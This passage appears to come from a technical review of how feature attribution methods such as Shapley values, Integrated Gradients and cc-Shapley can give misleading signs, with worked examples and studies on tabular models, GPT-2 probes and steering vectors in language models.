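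The hospital example, however, assumes that obesity causes a high heart rate. The conditional rule would give obesity the same credit if a high heart rate caused obesity, or if a third factor caused both, and in either case losing weight might not help. In the court example, analysts could also use a nonzero conditional value for race as a warning that the criminal record partly stands in for race. Chen and colleagues note that analysts can look for such stand-ins with ordinary correlations too.

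Michiels and colleagues propose splitting each conditional value into a direct part and an indirect part that works through other features. In the example of the two correlated features, the +0.08 is the sum of a direct part of −0.10 and an indirect part of +0.18, which comes from what feature 2 suggests about feature 1. An overseer who saw both parts would know that the positive sign comes from the correlation.

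Conditional values can also remove a misleading sign that arises in training. In the earlier example of a bank that records debt in both dollars and euros, training could end with weights of 1.2 and −0.2 on two identical columns. For a borrower with standardised debt of 1, the marginal values equal the weights, but both conditional values are 0.5. Even if the correlation were only .99, the conditional values would be 0.51 and 0.49 for a borrower with 1 in both columns. Caraker and colleagues prove that conditional values can't give a stable ranking of collinear features with equal causal effects, but in this example the signs would be stable even if the order changed from run to run. However, an overseer would no longer see the −0.2, which matters if one of the columns later becomes faulty.

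Shapley values can spread credit too widely across correlated features. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, study unsigned Shapley values that measure a feature's overall importance for prediction. If all features are perfectly correlated, one that has no effect on the outcome gets as much credit as those that do. Verdinelli and Wasserman also show that measures designed to remove the influence of correlation have other problems, including bias where data are sparse.

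### Adding the direction of cause and effect

Neither rule uses information about which feature affects which. In 2020, Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values, which use this information. The same year, Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use the conditional rule but count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. The table applies all these methods to the earlier case with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$.

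| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +1.19 | −0.26 |
| Conditional | +0.86 | +0.08 |
| Causal, if a third variable affects both | +1.19 | −0.26 |
| Causal, if feature 1 affects feature 2 | +1.03 | −0.10 |
| Causal, if feature 2 affects feature 1 | +1.01 | −0.08 |
| Asymmetric, if feature 1 affects feature 2 | +0.88 | +0.05 |
| Asymmetric, if feature 2 affects feature 1 | +0.83 | +0.10 |

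Each row adds up to the same output of 0.93, apart from rounding, so an overseer can't use completeness to choose between them. All three causal values of feature 2 are negative here, but the direction of influence can also change the sign. With a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.594 for feature 1, the causal value of feature 2 would be +0.04 if feature 2 affected feature 1, and −0.10 if feature 1 affected feature 2.

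The conditional values are the averages of the two asymmetric rows. Rozenfeld takes this as evidence that the conditional rule is unsound, because the rule treats a correlation as if each feature caused the other. This is a strong objection to reading conditional values as effects. But they can also be read without assuming any causes, as the change in a well-informed observer's expectation of the output when the observer learns each feature's value.

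Other researchers have developed variants for particular purposes. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes asymmetric values as an honest measure of importance for large sets of features such as genes. *RelShap* (2026) considers features that other features determine exactly, as date of birth determines age. In its linear example, half of the derived feature's marginal value moves to the feature that determines it. That feature's value can change sign if the derived feature pushes the output strongly in the opposite direction.

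### When the outcome causes the features

In many prediction problems, the outcome affects the features instead of the other way round. For example, a doctor predicts a disease from the symptoms it causes. In *cc-Shapley*, Jörg Martin and Stefan Haufe show how ordinary Shapley values can mislead in such cases. They apply the conditional rule to the outcome itself, so $v(S)$ is the expected outcome given the known features, not the expected output of a trained model.

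In their main example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes, but the patient has already eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate content of the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is random noise. Carbohydrates are unrelated to diabetes in this example. But among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have the disease, because breakfast accounts for more of their glucose. With a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 99% for a patient with a carbohydrate intake of 20 and less than 0.1% for one with an intake of 100.

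High carbohydrate intake therefore gets negative Shapley values, and a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. The values are negative because the calculation holds glucose fixed, and glucose is a collider, a common effect of breakfast and diabetes.

The same problem can reverse the sign of a real risk factor's attribution. In a second invented example, a higher body mass index raises the probability of diabetes, from 12% at an index of 25 to 27% at 35. Diabetes and body mass both raise two measures of blood sugar. When the calculation holds these measures fixed, a high body mass index accounts for part of the high blood sugar, which makes diabetes less likely. The index is positively associated with diabetes when it is the only known feature, but that comparison gets only a third of the weight in a Shapley value with three features. The index's Shapley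 value is therefore negative overall, and a high index looks protective.

Martin and Haufe propose causal-context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values, to prevent this. They keep the feature of interest as an observation but set the other features, its context, by intervention:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

The calculation has five steps:

1. Build a causal model of the data, with a diagram of what affects what and an equation for each variable.
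2. Choose a context $S$ and remove every influence on the features in it. Draw their values from their original joint distribution instead.
3. Generate new data from the altered model. Train one predictor of the outcome on the context alone and another on the context plus the feature $X_j$.
4. Subtract the first predictor's output from the second's for the case in question.
5. Repeat this for every possible context and average the differences with the usual Shapley weights.

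In the breakfast example, the glucose level is set by intervention, so it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. Carbohydrates then carry no information about diabetes, and their value is zero. In the other example, body mass index gets a positive value for high-risk patients, the same value it would get if it were the only known feature. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature without an open causal or non-causal path to the outcome gets a value of zero. This satisfies the requirement that important features be statistically associated with the target, while allowing for features that are informative only in combination.

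The feature of interest must remain an observation. Setting a person's glucose level by intervention would neither cause nor cure diabetes, so a method that set it would give glucose no credit. Do-Shapley values have this problem because they set all the features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) distinguishes them from the causal values of Heskes and colleagues, which use the same interventions but explain a model's output instead of the outcome. Martin and Haufe found that those causal values still gave high carbohydrate intake a negative sign. That sign correctly describes the model, as the sign for practice did in the hiring example.

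### How far the evidence goes

Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight features and an outcome. For each model, they compared one feature's coefficient on its own with its coefficient when they observed a second feature and when they set that second feature by intervention. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while setting it made almost no difference. They plot these coefficients but don't count how many changed sign. Any rate of sign reversals would also depend on how they generated the models, in which each possible causal link had an 80% chance of being present.

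Their real data come from a 2005 study of proteins in cells, with a published diagram of how the proteins affect one another. They predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the levels of the others. The protein PKC had a slight positive association with PKA on its own, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. Its cc-Shapley values stayed positive. The difference is consistent with collider bias, since the diagram shows several colliders between the two proteins. But matching the simple association doesn't prove that the positive sign is correct, and the researchers had no independent measure of the right attributions.

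cc-Shapley also leaves confounding in place, because the feature of interest is observed rather than set. In the kidney-stone data, the puncture method did worse than open surgery on both small and large stones. Yet if stone size is the only common cause of treatment and success, the puncture method has a cc-Shapley value of +0.4 percentage points for a patient with small stones. This value is the average of two differences, because the puncture method's success rate is 2.3 points above average across all patients and 1.6 points below average among those with small stones.

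The cc-Shapley values need not add up to the total either. For the patient with a glucose reading of 130 and a carbohydrate intake of 20, the probability of diabetes is 84 percentage points above average. Ordinary Shapley values assign 44 points to glucose and 41 to carbohydrates, which add up to 84 apart from rounding. cc-Shapley assigns 44 points to glucose and zero to carbohydrates, so it removes the credit for carbohydrates without giving it to glucose.

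For an overseer, the more serious limitation is that cc-Shapley values explain the outcome rather than the model's output, so two models trained on the same data would get identical explanations even if only one relied on an unacceptable feature. Martin and Haufe suggest that analysts could replace the outcome with a model's output, for instance by adding the output to the causal diagram as an effect of all the inputs. In the breakfast example, however, high carbohydrate intake would then get a negative value again.

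Calculating the values also takes a lot of computation. With ten features, following the definition directly would mean training more than 10,000 predictors. Analysts also need the right causal diagram and have to assume that it leaves out no common causes. In the experiment with random models, an algorithm recovered the diagrams from the data, but it relies on linear effects and noise that isn't normally distributed, and the simulated data had both. *Causal SHAP* (2025) likewise estimates the diagram from data, using the PC algorithm. When only two features are correlated, that algorithm can't determine which one affects the other, and the sign of an attribution can depend on that direction.

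These demands keep causal values out of many practical systems. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) left them out of a comparison of Shapley methods because they often need models or assumptions that don't suit fast, high-volume decisions such as fraud checks. The study tested eight other ways of handling missing features, including marginal and conditional rules, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants. None of the eight improved participants' accuracy compared with no explanation, but the explanations consistently increased their confidence.

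## The baseline and the direction of the model's response

An attribution's sign can mislead even when a model has only one feature, and so no correlated features. The attribution compares the model's output at the input with its output at a baseline, which may be far from the input. If the response is curved, the output can be lower at the input than at the baseline, making the attribution negative, even though a slight increase in the feature would raise the output.

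### One feature, opposite signs

Take the model $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ and a case with $x = 1$. Let the baseline be a set of cases spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, so that $x$ has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. Completeness settles the attribution, because the only feature must receive the whole difference from the baseline:

$$\phi = f(1) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = (a - 1) - 0.75a = \frac{a}{4} - 1, \qquad f'(1) = 2a - 1.$$

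| $a$ | Attribution | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.25 | −3 |
| 0.25 | −0.94 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.75 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.50 | +3 |
| 4 | 0 | +7 |
| 5 | +0.25 | +9 |

The attribution and the model's response to a small increase in $x$ have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4. At $a = 2$, for example, the output is 1 for this case and 1.5 on average over the baseline, so the attribution is −0.5. Yet raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output to 1.32. At $a = 4$, the attribution is zero although the output is very sensitive to the feature.

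If $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the signs are opposite about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result for models of the form $ax^n - x$, again at $x = 1$. If the baseline average of $x^n$ is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign in 25% to 50% of draws. Their proof also needs the baseline mean of $x$ to be zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result. With a baseline mean of 0.8 and a mean square of 0.7, the quadratic model gives opposite signs in only about 6% of draws. With a single baseline point at 0, it does so in 15%. These rates also depend on the normal distribution for $a$, which is mathematically convenient but doesn't come from training a model.

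### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

The quadratic model has only one adjustable number. For more flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues show that an attribution can be unrelated to the model's behaviour near the case. Their result covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the marginal rule. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

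The result rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that combine any chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks can do this when the chosen behaviour is also piecewise linear.

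The bank's income model shows how the proof works. An applicant has an average income of 0, and the baseline is a person with an income of −1. For incomes between −0.2 and 0.2, the score for default risk is $-2x$, so a small raise lowers the predicted risk. The attribution is $f(0) - f(-1)$, which equals $-f(-1)$ because the score at 0 is 0. The formula near the applicant doesn't determine the score at −1. If the line to the left of −0.2 climbs to a score of 3 at −1, the attribution is −3, but if it drops to −3, the attribution is +3. Changing the slope of that line can produce any attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the applicant.

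It follows that a model in which a raise lowers the risk and a model in which a raise increases it can have the same attribution. Suppose that a user has some rule for turning the attribution into a verdict. The rule must give the same verdict for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. Flipping a coin is right half of the time about each. In the terms of hypothesis testing,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

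where the two quantities are the rule's success rates for the two kinds of behaviour, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Random guessing already achieves equality.

The result also applies to whether the output responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated benefit of a drug. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it requires a feature with more than a few possible values and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. Even so, a criterion that affects the estimated benefit can have a Shapley value of zero if it raises the estimate when applied alone and lowers it by the same amount in combination with others.

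### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem concerns guarantees, so a rule that was right about every model except one of each kind would still score zero on both measures. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their construction yields infinitely many counterexamples, but an overseer can't infer from this how often training produces one.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, whereas complete and linear methods can fail however small the change. But how small the change must be depends on how sharply the model curves, which the gradient does not reveal. For a change of fixed size, the argument against SHAP also applies to the gradient. Two models may both have a slope of −2 at the applicant's exact income, but one keeps falling while the other turns sharply upwards just beyond it. The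 gradient alone cannot distinguish them, so in the worst case it is also no better than guessing. If the gradient nevertheless works well for real networks, failing a worst-case test is weak evidence that a method fails in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, covering wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and picked 20 test cases. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded whether the average output was higher above or below the feature's actual value. To infer the answer from the attribution, they predicted "higher above" whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold, and they tried 40 thresholds.

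SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments, which included a second task of finding the features the output was sensitive to. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed about as well as guessing. The researchers suggest that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, so the slope at one point is a fair guide to the surrounding area.

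Part of the poor result for SHAP and Integrated Gradients may come from the threshold rule used in the test. When the baseline is the average, below-average values get attributions with the opposite sign to the weight, as in the bank's income model. The rule would therefore be close to guessing even for a linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues remark that every method recovers the behaviour of a linear model exactly. For these two methods, though, the user must first divide the attribution by the difference between the feature's value and the baseline, which the tested rule doesn't do.

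One of their findings fits this explanation. They ran Integrated Gradients with two baselines, one with every feature at its average and the other with every feature at its minimum. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the second baseline always gives the sign of the weight. The minimum baseline generally worked better in the experiments, but it was still often close to guessing, so the position of the baseline can't be the only cause.

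Dividing an Integrated Gradients attribution by the feature's distance from a single baseline gives the average slope along the path. That average has the same sign as the slope at the input if the slope never changes sign along the path. The calculation already produces the slopes an overseer would need to check for a sign change, since it approximates the integral using points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough. In the quadratic model with $a = 0.75$ and a baseline of 0, the slope starts at −1 and ends at +0.5. The average is −0.25, which has the opposite sign to the slope at the input, but the change of sign along the path shows that the average may be misleading.

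*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that slopes and attributions can differ in an accurate network. The researchers trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos consisting of three equations from a simplified model of convection. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data. Across 500 sampled states, its slopes had almost no correlation (−0.08 to 0.02) with attributions that weight the slope by the input, such as gradient times input. When the researchers ignored the signs, the correlation reached 0.35.

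Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could also calculate the exact slopes and contributions without using the network. The exact slopes differ from the exact contributions in the same way, so errors in the network cannot explain the difference. Two of the three variables are positive about as often as they are negative. This symmetry alone pushes the correlation towards zero, as above-average and below-average incomes do in the bank's model, so the low correlation does not measure how often the signs are wrong.

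The experiments show that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed functions, but they don't give an overseer a general error rate. They cover small networks and a rule that handles even linear models badly, and the Lorenz network has only three inputs. To find out how often a sign is wrong in a particular system, someone would have to compare the system's attributions with its measured responses.

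### How a different baseline changes the sign

In a linear model, moving the baseline reverses the sign of a feature's attribution exactly when the feature's value lies between the old baseline and the new one. The bank applicant's income of −1 has an attribution of +2 when the baseline is an average earner, but −2 when the baseline is someone with an income of −2.

A curved response can produce stranger results. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) discusses a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Analysts often use zero as a baseline, but a blood sugar of zero would be fatal. A patient with that value would get a blood sugar attribution of zero, because the input would equal the baseline.

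The attribution for a less extreme patient can be positive or negative. Suppose the model's risk score is $((b - 90)/10)^2$, where $b$ is the blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre. A patient with a reading of 50 then has a score of 16.

| Baseline reading | Score at the baseline | Patient's attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | −65 |
| 90 | 0 | +16 |
| 150 | 36 | −20 |

Every row has the same model, the same patient and the same slope of −0.8, so a slightly higher sugar reading would lower the risk. With a baseline of zero, the chart would show a dangerously low reading as strong evidence of safety.

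When features interact, changing the baseline of one feature can change the attribution of another. Sarpong and Commey use the model $x_1x_2$ and the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, and with a baseline of (2, 0), it gives them −½ and 1½. The two attributions add up to 1 in all three cases.

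How often this happens in real networks is less clear than the literature suggests. Sarpong and Commey cite an article by Sturmfels and colleagues for the claim that, with the same model and input, a baseline of zeros and an average baseline can give opposite signs for most features. But that article doesn't compare signs. Its attribution maps, which cover four photographs, plot absolute values, and it doesn't include an average image among the baselines it tries with Integrated Gradients.

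The claim may still be true of some images. In a linear model of pixel brightness, a black baseline and an average-image baseline give opposite signs to every pixel with a nonzero weight that is darker than the average image but not black. Most pixels in a dark photograph could be like this. Sturmfels and colleagues do show that the baseline strongly affects which pixels stand out. With a black baseline, for example, black pixels get no credit even if they make up the object in the picture.

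Other studies have measured how the baseline affects the quality of attributions, with mixed results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs. The method scored 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with an average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph, where higher is better. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) found little difference between baselines when it applied Integrated Gradients to a network's internal activations to measure the influence of concepts. An average baseline gave results close to those from a baseline of zeros, and even random noise largely preserved the ranking of images. Neither study counted how often attributions changed sign.

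Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and represents a complete absence of signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input. A black image may come close to this for object recognition, but an equivalent is harder to find for a patient, who always has some blood sugar, or for a physical system. Higgs and colleagues note that the Lorenz system, in its original units, never visits the state where all three variables are zero. For weather forecasts, they suggest comparing with the usual conditions for the day, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast, depending on the purpose.

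Sarpong and Commey reply to critics that dependence on the baseline is correct behaviour, much as they defend disagreement between methods. They see a failure only if researchers don't report the baseline, or if they present one choice of baseline as giving the canonical explanation.

This reply is correct but incomplete. Each figure in the blood sugar table is a true comparison, and the +16 is useful because it is the amount by which the risk would fall if the patient's reading returned to 90. But even with the baseline stated, the −65 isn't useful to a doctor, and none of the three signs describes the slope. The reply also depends on the reader knowing the baseline's value for the feature. A chart that gives the baseline only as "average" doesn't show whether this patient is above or below it.

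### Attributions as advice

People affected by a decision often want to know what they could change to get a better one. Researchers say an explanation provides recourse if it tells them. A rejected borrower who sees a large positive bar for debt may take it as advice to pay some off. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, examined when attributions can provide recourse. They treat the list of attributions as a direction in which to move. The method provides recourse if following that direction leads to a sufficient improvement whenever one is within the person's reach. The move can be any length, so only the direction matters.

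People also expect similar cases to get similar explanations, so a small change in the input shouldn't make the attributions jump. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, whatever non-trivial measure of improvement the person uses, there are some continuous models for which no attribution method can meet both requirements.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a model outputs $x^2$, and a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 but can move $x$ by at most 2. Moving left works from any starting point up to 0.75, and moving right works from any starting point of −0.75 or more. To indicate a direction that works, the attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it varies continuously with $x$, it must be zero somewhere between. At that point the person could succeed by moving either way, but an attribution of zero indicates neither direction.

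Integrated Gradients changes smoothly in such cases and so fails to provide recourse. For $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, the attribution is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Someone who wants to lower the output should move away from 0, which means left if $x$ is negative and right if $x$ is positive. If a negative attribution is read as a direction, it always points left, which is wrong when $x$ is positive. If it is read as a slope, it is wrong when $x$ is negative, because the slope there is positive.

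Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with an automatic check that accepts a profile picture only if there is enough contrast between the person and the background, measured by the squared difference in average brightness. One rejected picture would have passed with a darker background. But the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel an attribution of zero, SHAP gave a barely visible negative value throughout, and one version of LIME gave a large positive value throughout. None of these explanations would have helped, because lightening or darkening the whole picture by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged.

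The conflict arises wherever the best direction switches between neighbouring inputs for which either direction would work. Fokkema and colleagues expect this in most models beyond the simplest, including a linear model with one squared term. It doesn't arise for a linear classifier, or more generally when the accepted inputs form a region without dents or holes, because the nearest accepted point then shifts smoothly with the starting point. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues would give up smoothness rather than recourse. Counterfactual explanations, which name the nearest input with an acceptable result, always provide recourse when it is possible, but they can change abruptly between similar inputs. Another option is to list several directions, such as both left and right for anyone near zero in the $x^2$ example.

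The conflict between recourse and smoothness affects every attribution method, but only around points where the best direction switches. The earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues can apply at any input, but only to methods that are complete and linear.

### Querying the model directly

One can find out how the output responds to a change in a feature by changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from the exact question and testing it this way, and they used such tests to establish the right answers in their experiments. Each answer took 20 runs of the model per feature, or 200 for a table with ten features. A SHAP explanation of the same case could take 50,000 runs, because the researchers combined up to 500 sets of known features with 100 reference cases.

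A finite number of runs can miss something between the tested values. To get a guarantee, Bilodeau and colleagues assume a limit $L$ on how steep the model can be. Suppose the output starts at zero and the question is whether it reaches some level $\varepsilon$ as the feature rises by up to $\delta$. If it does, it can't fall back to zero immediately, so it stays positive over a stretch about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide. Each randomly chosen value has a chance of $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of landing there, and the chance that at least one of $n$ values does so is

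$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With a steepness limit of 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% threshold on the output, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so five queries give a 92% chance of detection. A feature with no effect never triggers a false alarm.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features change together. For ten features, the chance of detection per query is $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000, so a 90% chance of detection takes about 22,000 queries, close to the 20,000 that Bilodeau and colleagues report. This assumes that the peak isn't at the edge of the tested range. A peak in a corner halves the width for every feature, which raises the number to about 22 million. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that must work for all models of limited steepness. Methods that exploit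 the structure of a particular network may need far fewer queries, but their guarantees depend on that structure.

An overseer with a narrower question can avoid most of this computation. One run can show whether an extra 5,000 dollars of income would change this applicant's result, or how the result would change if income rose and debt fell by stated amounts at the same time. The overseer still has to decide which entries to change together, because a real rise in income might also alter the applicant's savings or repayments, and the model contains no information about that.

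## Averaging attributions over many cases

An overseer with thousands of decisions to review can't query the model about every one, so analysts usually summarise its behaviour over a whole dataset. They may fit a line to the outputs, average each feature's attributions, or average the effect of an intervention. The sign of any of these summaries can be wrong for many individual cases, and the sign of a fitted line can be wrong for all of them.

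### Two ways to lose a sign

In the model $f = -x + 6g$, suppose $g$ is 0 for half of the cases and 1 for the other half. The mean of $x$ is 0 in the first group and 2 in the second, and its variance is 1 within each group. Raising $x$ by 1 lowers the output by 1 in every case, but an analyst who fits a line to the outputs using $x$ alone gets a slope of +0.5.

The output averages 0 in the first group and 4 in the second. From one group to the other, it therefore rises by 4 while $x$ rises by 2, a slope of +2. Half of the variance of $x$ lies within the groups and half between them, so the fitted slope is

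$$\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac12(+2) = +0.5.$$

This is the same reversal as in the kidney-stone data, but here it misdescribes a model instead of a treatment. If the group's effect were $c$ instead of 6, the slope would be $c/4 - 1$, which is positive, and so has the wrong sign, whenever $c$ exceeds 4. Adding $g$ to the fit restores the slope of −1. Partial dependence also gives a slope of −1, since the average output is 3 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$.

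Neither remedy works when features interact. Suppose raising $x$ by 1 raises the output by 1 in 60% of cases and lowers it by 1 in the other 40%, depending on a second feature. The average effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, which has the wrong sign for 40% of cases. Partial dependence gives the same +0.2 because it averages over the second feature. As with negative suppression, more data would only make the misleading sign look more certain.

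*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists averaged association reversal among the relatives of Simpson's paradox. It occurs when the overall association differs from the average of the associations within the groups. The first example qualifies because +0.5 is not the average of −1 and −1. The second does not, since +0.2 is the correct average, but no individual case has an effect of +0.2.

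### Summaries of SHAP values

Signed attributions also tend to cancel when averaged. In the bank's income model, the positive bars of low earners and the negative bars of high earners average to exactly zero. Most SHAP summaries therefore average the absolute values, which ranks the features but doesn't show the direction of their effects.

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to restore the direction of each feature's effect. The method selects the features with the largest average absolute SHAP values, fits a linear model to the original model's outputs using only those features, and reports each coefficient with a confidence interval. It also reports how much of the variation in the outputs the linear model explains. A feature can rank first and still have a coefficient of zero, for example if the output depends on its square and its values are symmetric around zero.

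The omitted-group reversal can happen here too, because the linear model leaves out every feature that wasn't selected. It wouldn't happen in the example above if the analyst selected two features. Nor would it happen with only one, because the analyst would pick $g$, which has an average absolute SHAP value of 3, compared with about 1.2 for $x$. But if the group's effect were spread over many features that each carry a little information about the group, most of them could be left out.

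Kim and colleagues applied the method to random forests, which average many decision trees, on seven tabular datasets. The share of selected features whose confidence interval included zero ranged from 0% for aerofoil noise and power plant output to 36% for bike rentals. For bike rentals, the linear model explained only 40% of the variation in the outputs, so its coefficients described the forest poorly in any case. These percentages don't measure how often a feature's effect has the opposite sign to its coefficient, since a feature with a clearly positive coefficient may still have a negative effect in 40% of cases, as in the interaction example.

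### Averaged SHAP values and interventions in GPT-2

Samuel Xie and Noura Al-Moubayed compared averaged and individual attributions in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations in one layer into 32,768 features. They then trained two small separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.

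The researchers used SHAP to explain the probes' scores. To measure causal effects, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful" changed. They focused on 116 features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe.

The first comparison used signed SHAP values averaged over 2,000 sentences. Their correlation with the effect of strengthening each feature was −0.05 for the linear probe and −0.16 for the network, and neither was statistically significant. The second comparison took 100 sentences one at a time and measured the effect of removing each feature. The table gives the average correlation across the features active in each sentence.

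| Probe | SHAP values for that sentence | SHAP values averaged over all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | +0.14 | −0.31 |
| Network | +0.09 | −0.44 |

The individual attributions agreed only weakly with the measured directions, but they did better than the averages in about nine sentences out of ten. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

For the linear probe, the arithmetic points to a more specific cause. The averaged SHAP value of a feature is

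$$\text{weight} \times (\text{mean in the 2,000 sentences} - \text{mean in the background}),$$

where the background is the 100 sentences that serve as the baseline. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the two means differ only by chance. Whether the average has the same sign as the weight is therefore also a matter of chance. The weights themselves had a correlation of +0.41 with the effects of strengthening the features. The probe did contain information about direction, and the averaged SHAP values lost it.

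Chance could also explain why the averages contradicted the interventions rather than just being uninformative. Most of these features are zero in most sentences, so a few strong activations in the background sample can push a feature's background mean far above its mean in the larger sample. The feature then gets a large average attribution with the opposite sign to its weight. The researchers chose their candidates partly by the size of this average, which would favour such features. They also used the same averages for all 100 sentences, so one unrepresentative background could produce the same error in all of them. Repeating the analysis with other backgrounds would test this explanation.

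A further experiment used sentences in which the cause of a change in sentiment was known. The researchers either deleted the only emotional word from a sentence or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They checked whether SHAP gave higher values to features whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for deletions. GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction in 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did affect the model's output.

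The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. The design may also have contributed, because they read the features at the last position in the text, right after an inserted clause, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence. Averaging made no difference when the test used insertions, where individual and averaged SHAP values both scored 0.79.

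The study's main limit is that the attributions explain the probes, while the interventions measure GPT-2. A probe can use a feature that GPT-2 ignores, or one that GPT-2 uses in the opposite way. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) documents directions in a model's activations that reliably indicate a concept but suppress it when added to the activations. For such a direction, a probe's attribution could be positive and the intervention's effect negative, and both would be correct. The low correlations therefore show that an overseer can't use explanations of a probe to predict what a feature does in the language model, but SHAP may still have described the probes accurately.

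### Opposite effects in language models

Research on steering gives the closest thing to a rate of reversal in language models. A steering vector is the average difference between a model's activations on answers that show some behaviour and its activations on answers that don't. Adding this vector to the activations should make the behaviour more likely.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested such vectors on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with 36 multiple-choice datasets. All seven ways of constructing the vectors had an average effect in the intended direction. But in about a third of individual samples, steering made the intended answer less likely. This share varied from 3% to 50% between datasets and was lower where the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions.

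The groups with opposite effects can sometimes be identified. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which introduced the term "anti-steerable" for these samples, links part of the variation in effect to irrelevant details such as whether the intended answer was option A or B. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that some vectors, trained only to turn wrong answers into right ones, helped on questions the model would have got wrong but often did harm on questions it would have got right.

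These rates count every shift in the wrong direction, however small, and a vector with no real effect would shift about half the samples the wrong way by chance. A rate of 50% could therefore mean strong opposite effects or none. The studies also measured interventions, not attributions, so they show how often a single sign fails to describe a direction's effect, but not how often an attribution method gets that sign wrong.

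In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent the effects of single features are. They removed one sparse autoencoder feature from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in many contexts and recorded how all the logits changed. Each change is a direction in the space of possible next words. The first measure is the average similarity between pairs of these directions, which is 1 if they are all the same. The second measure, for effects that lie along one line, is the share of contexts in which the effect points in the less common direction.

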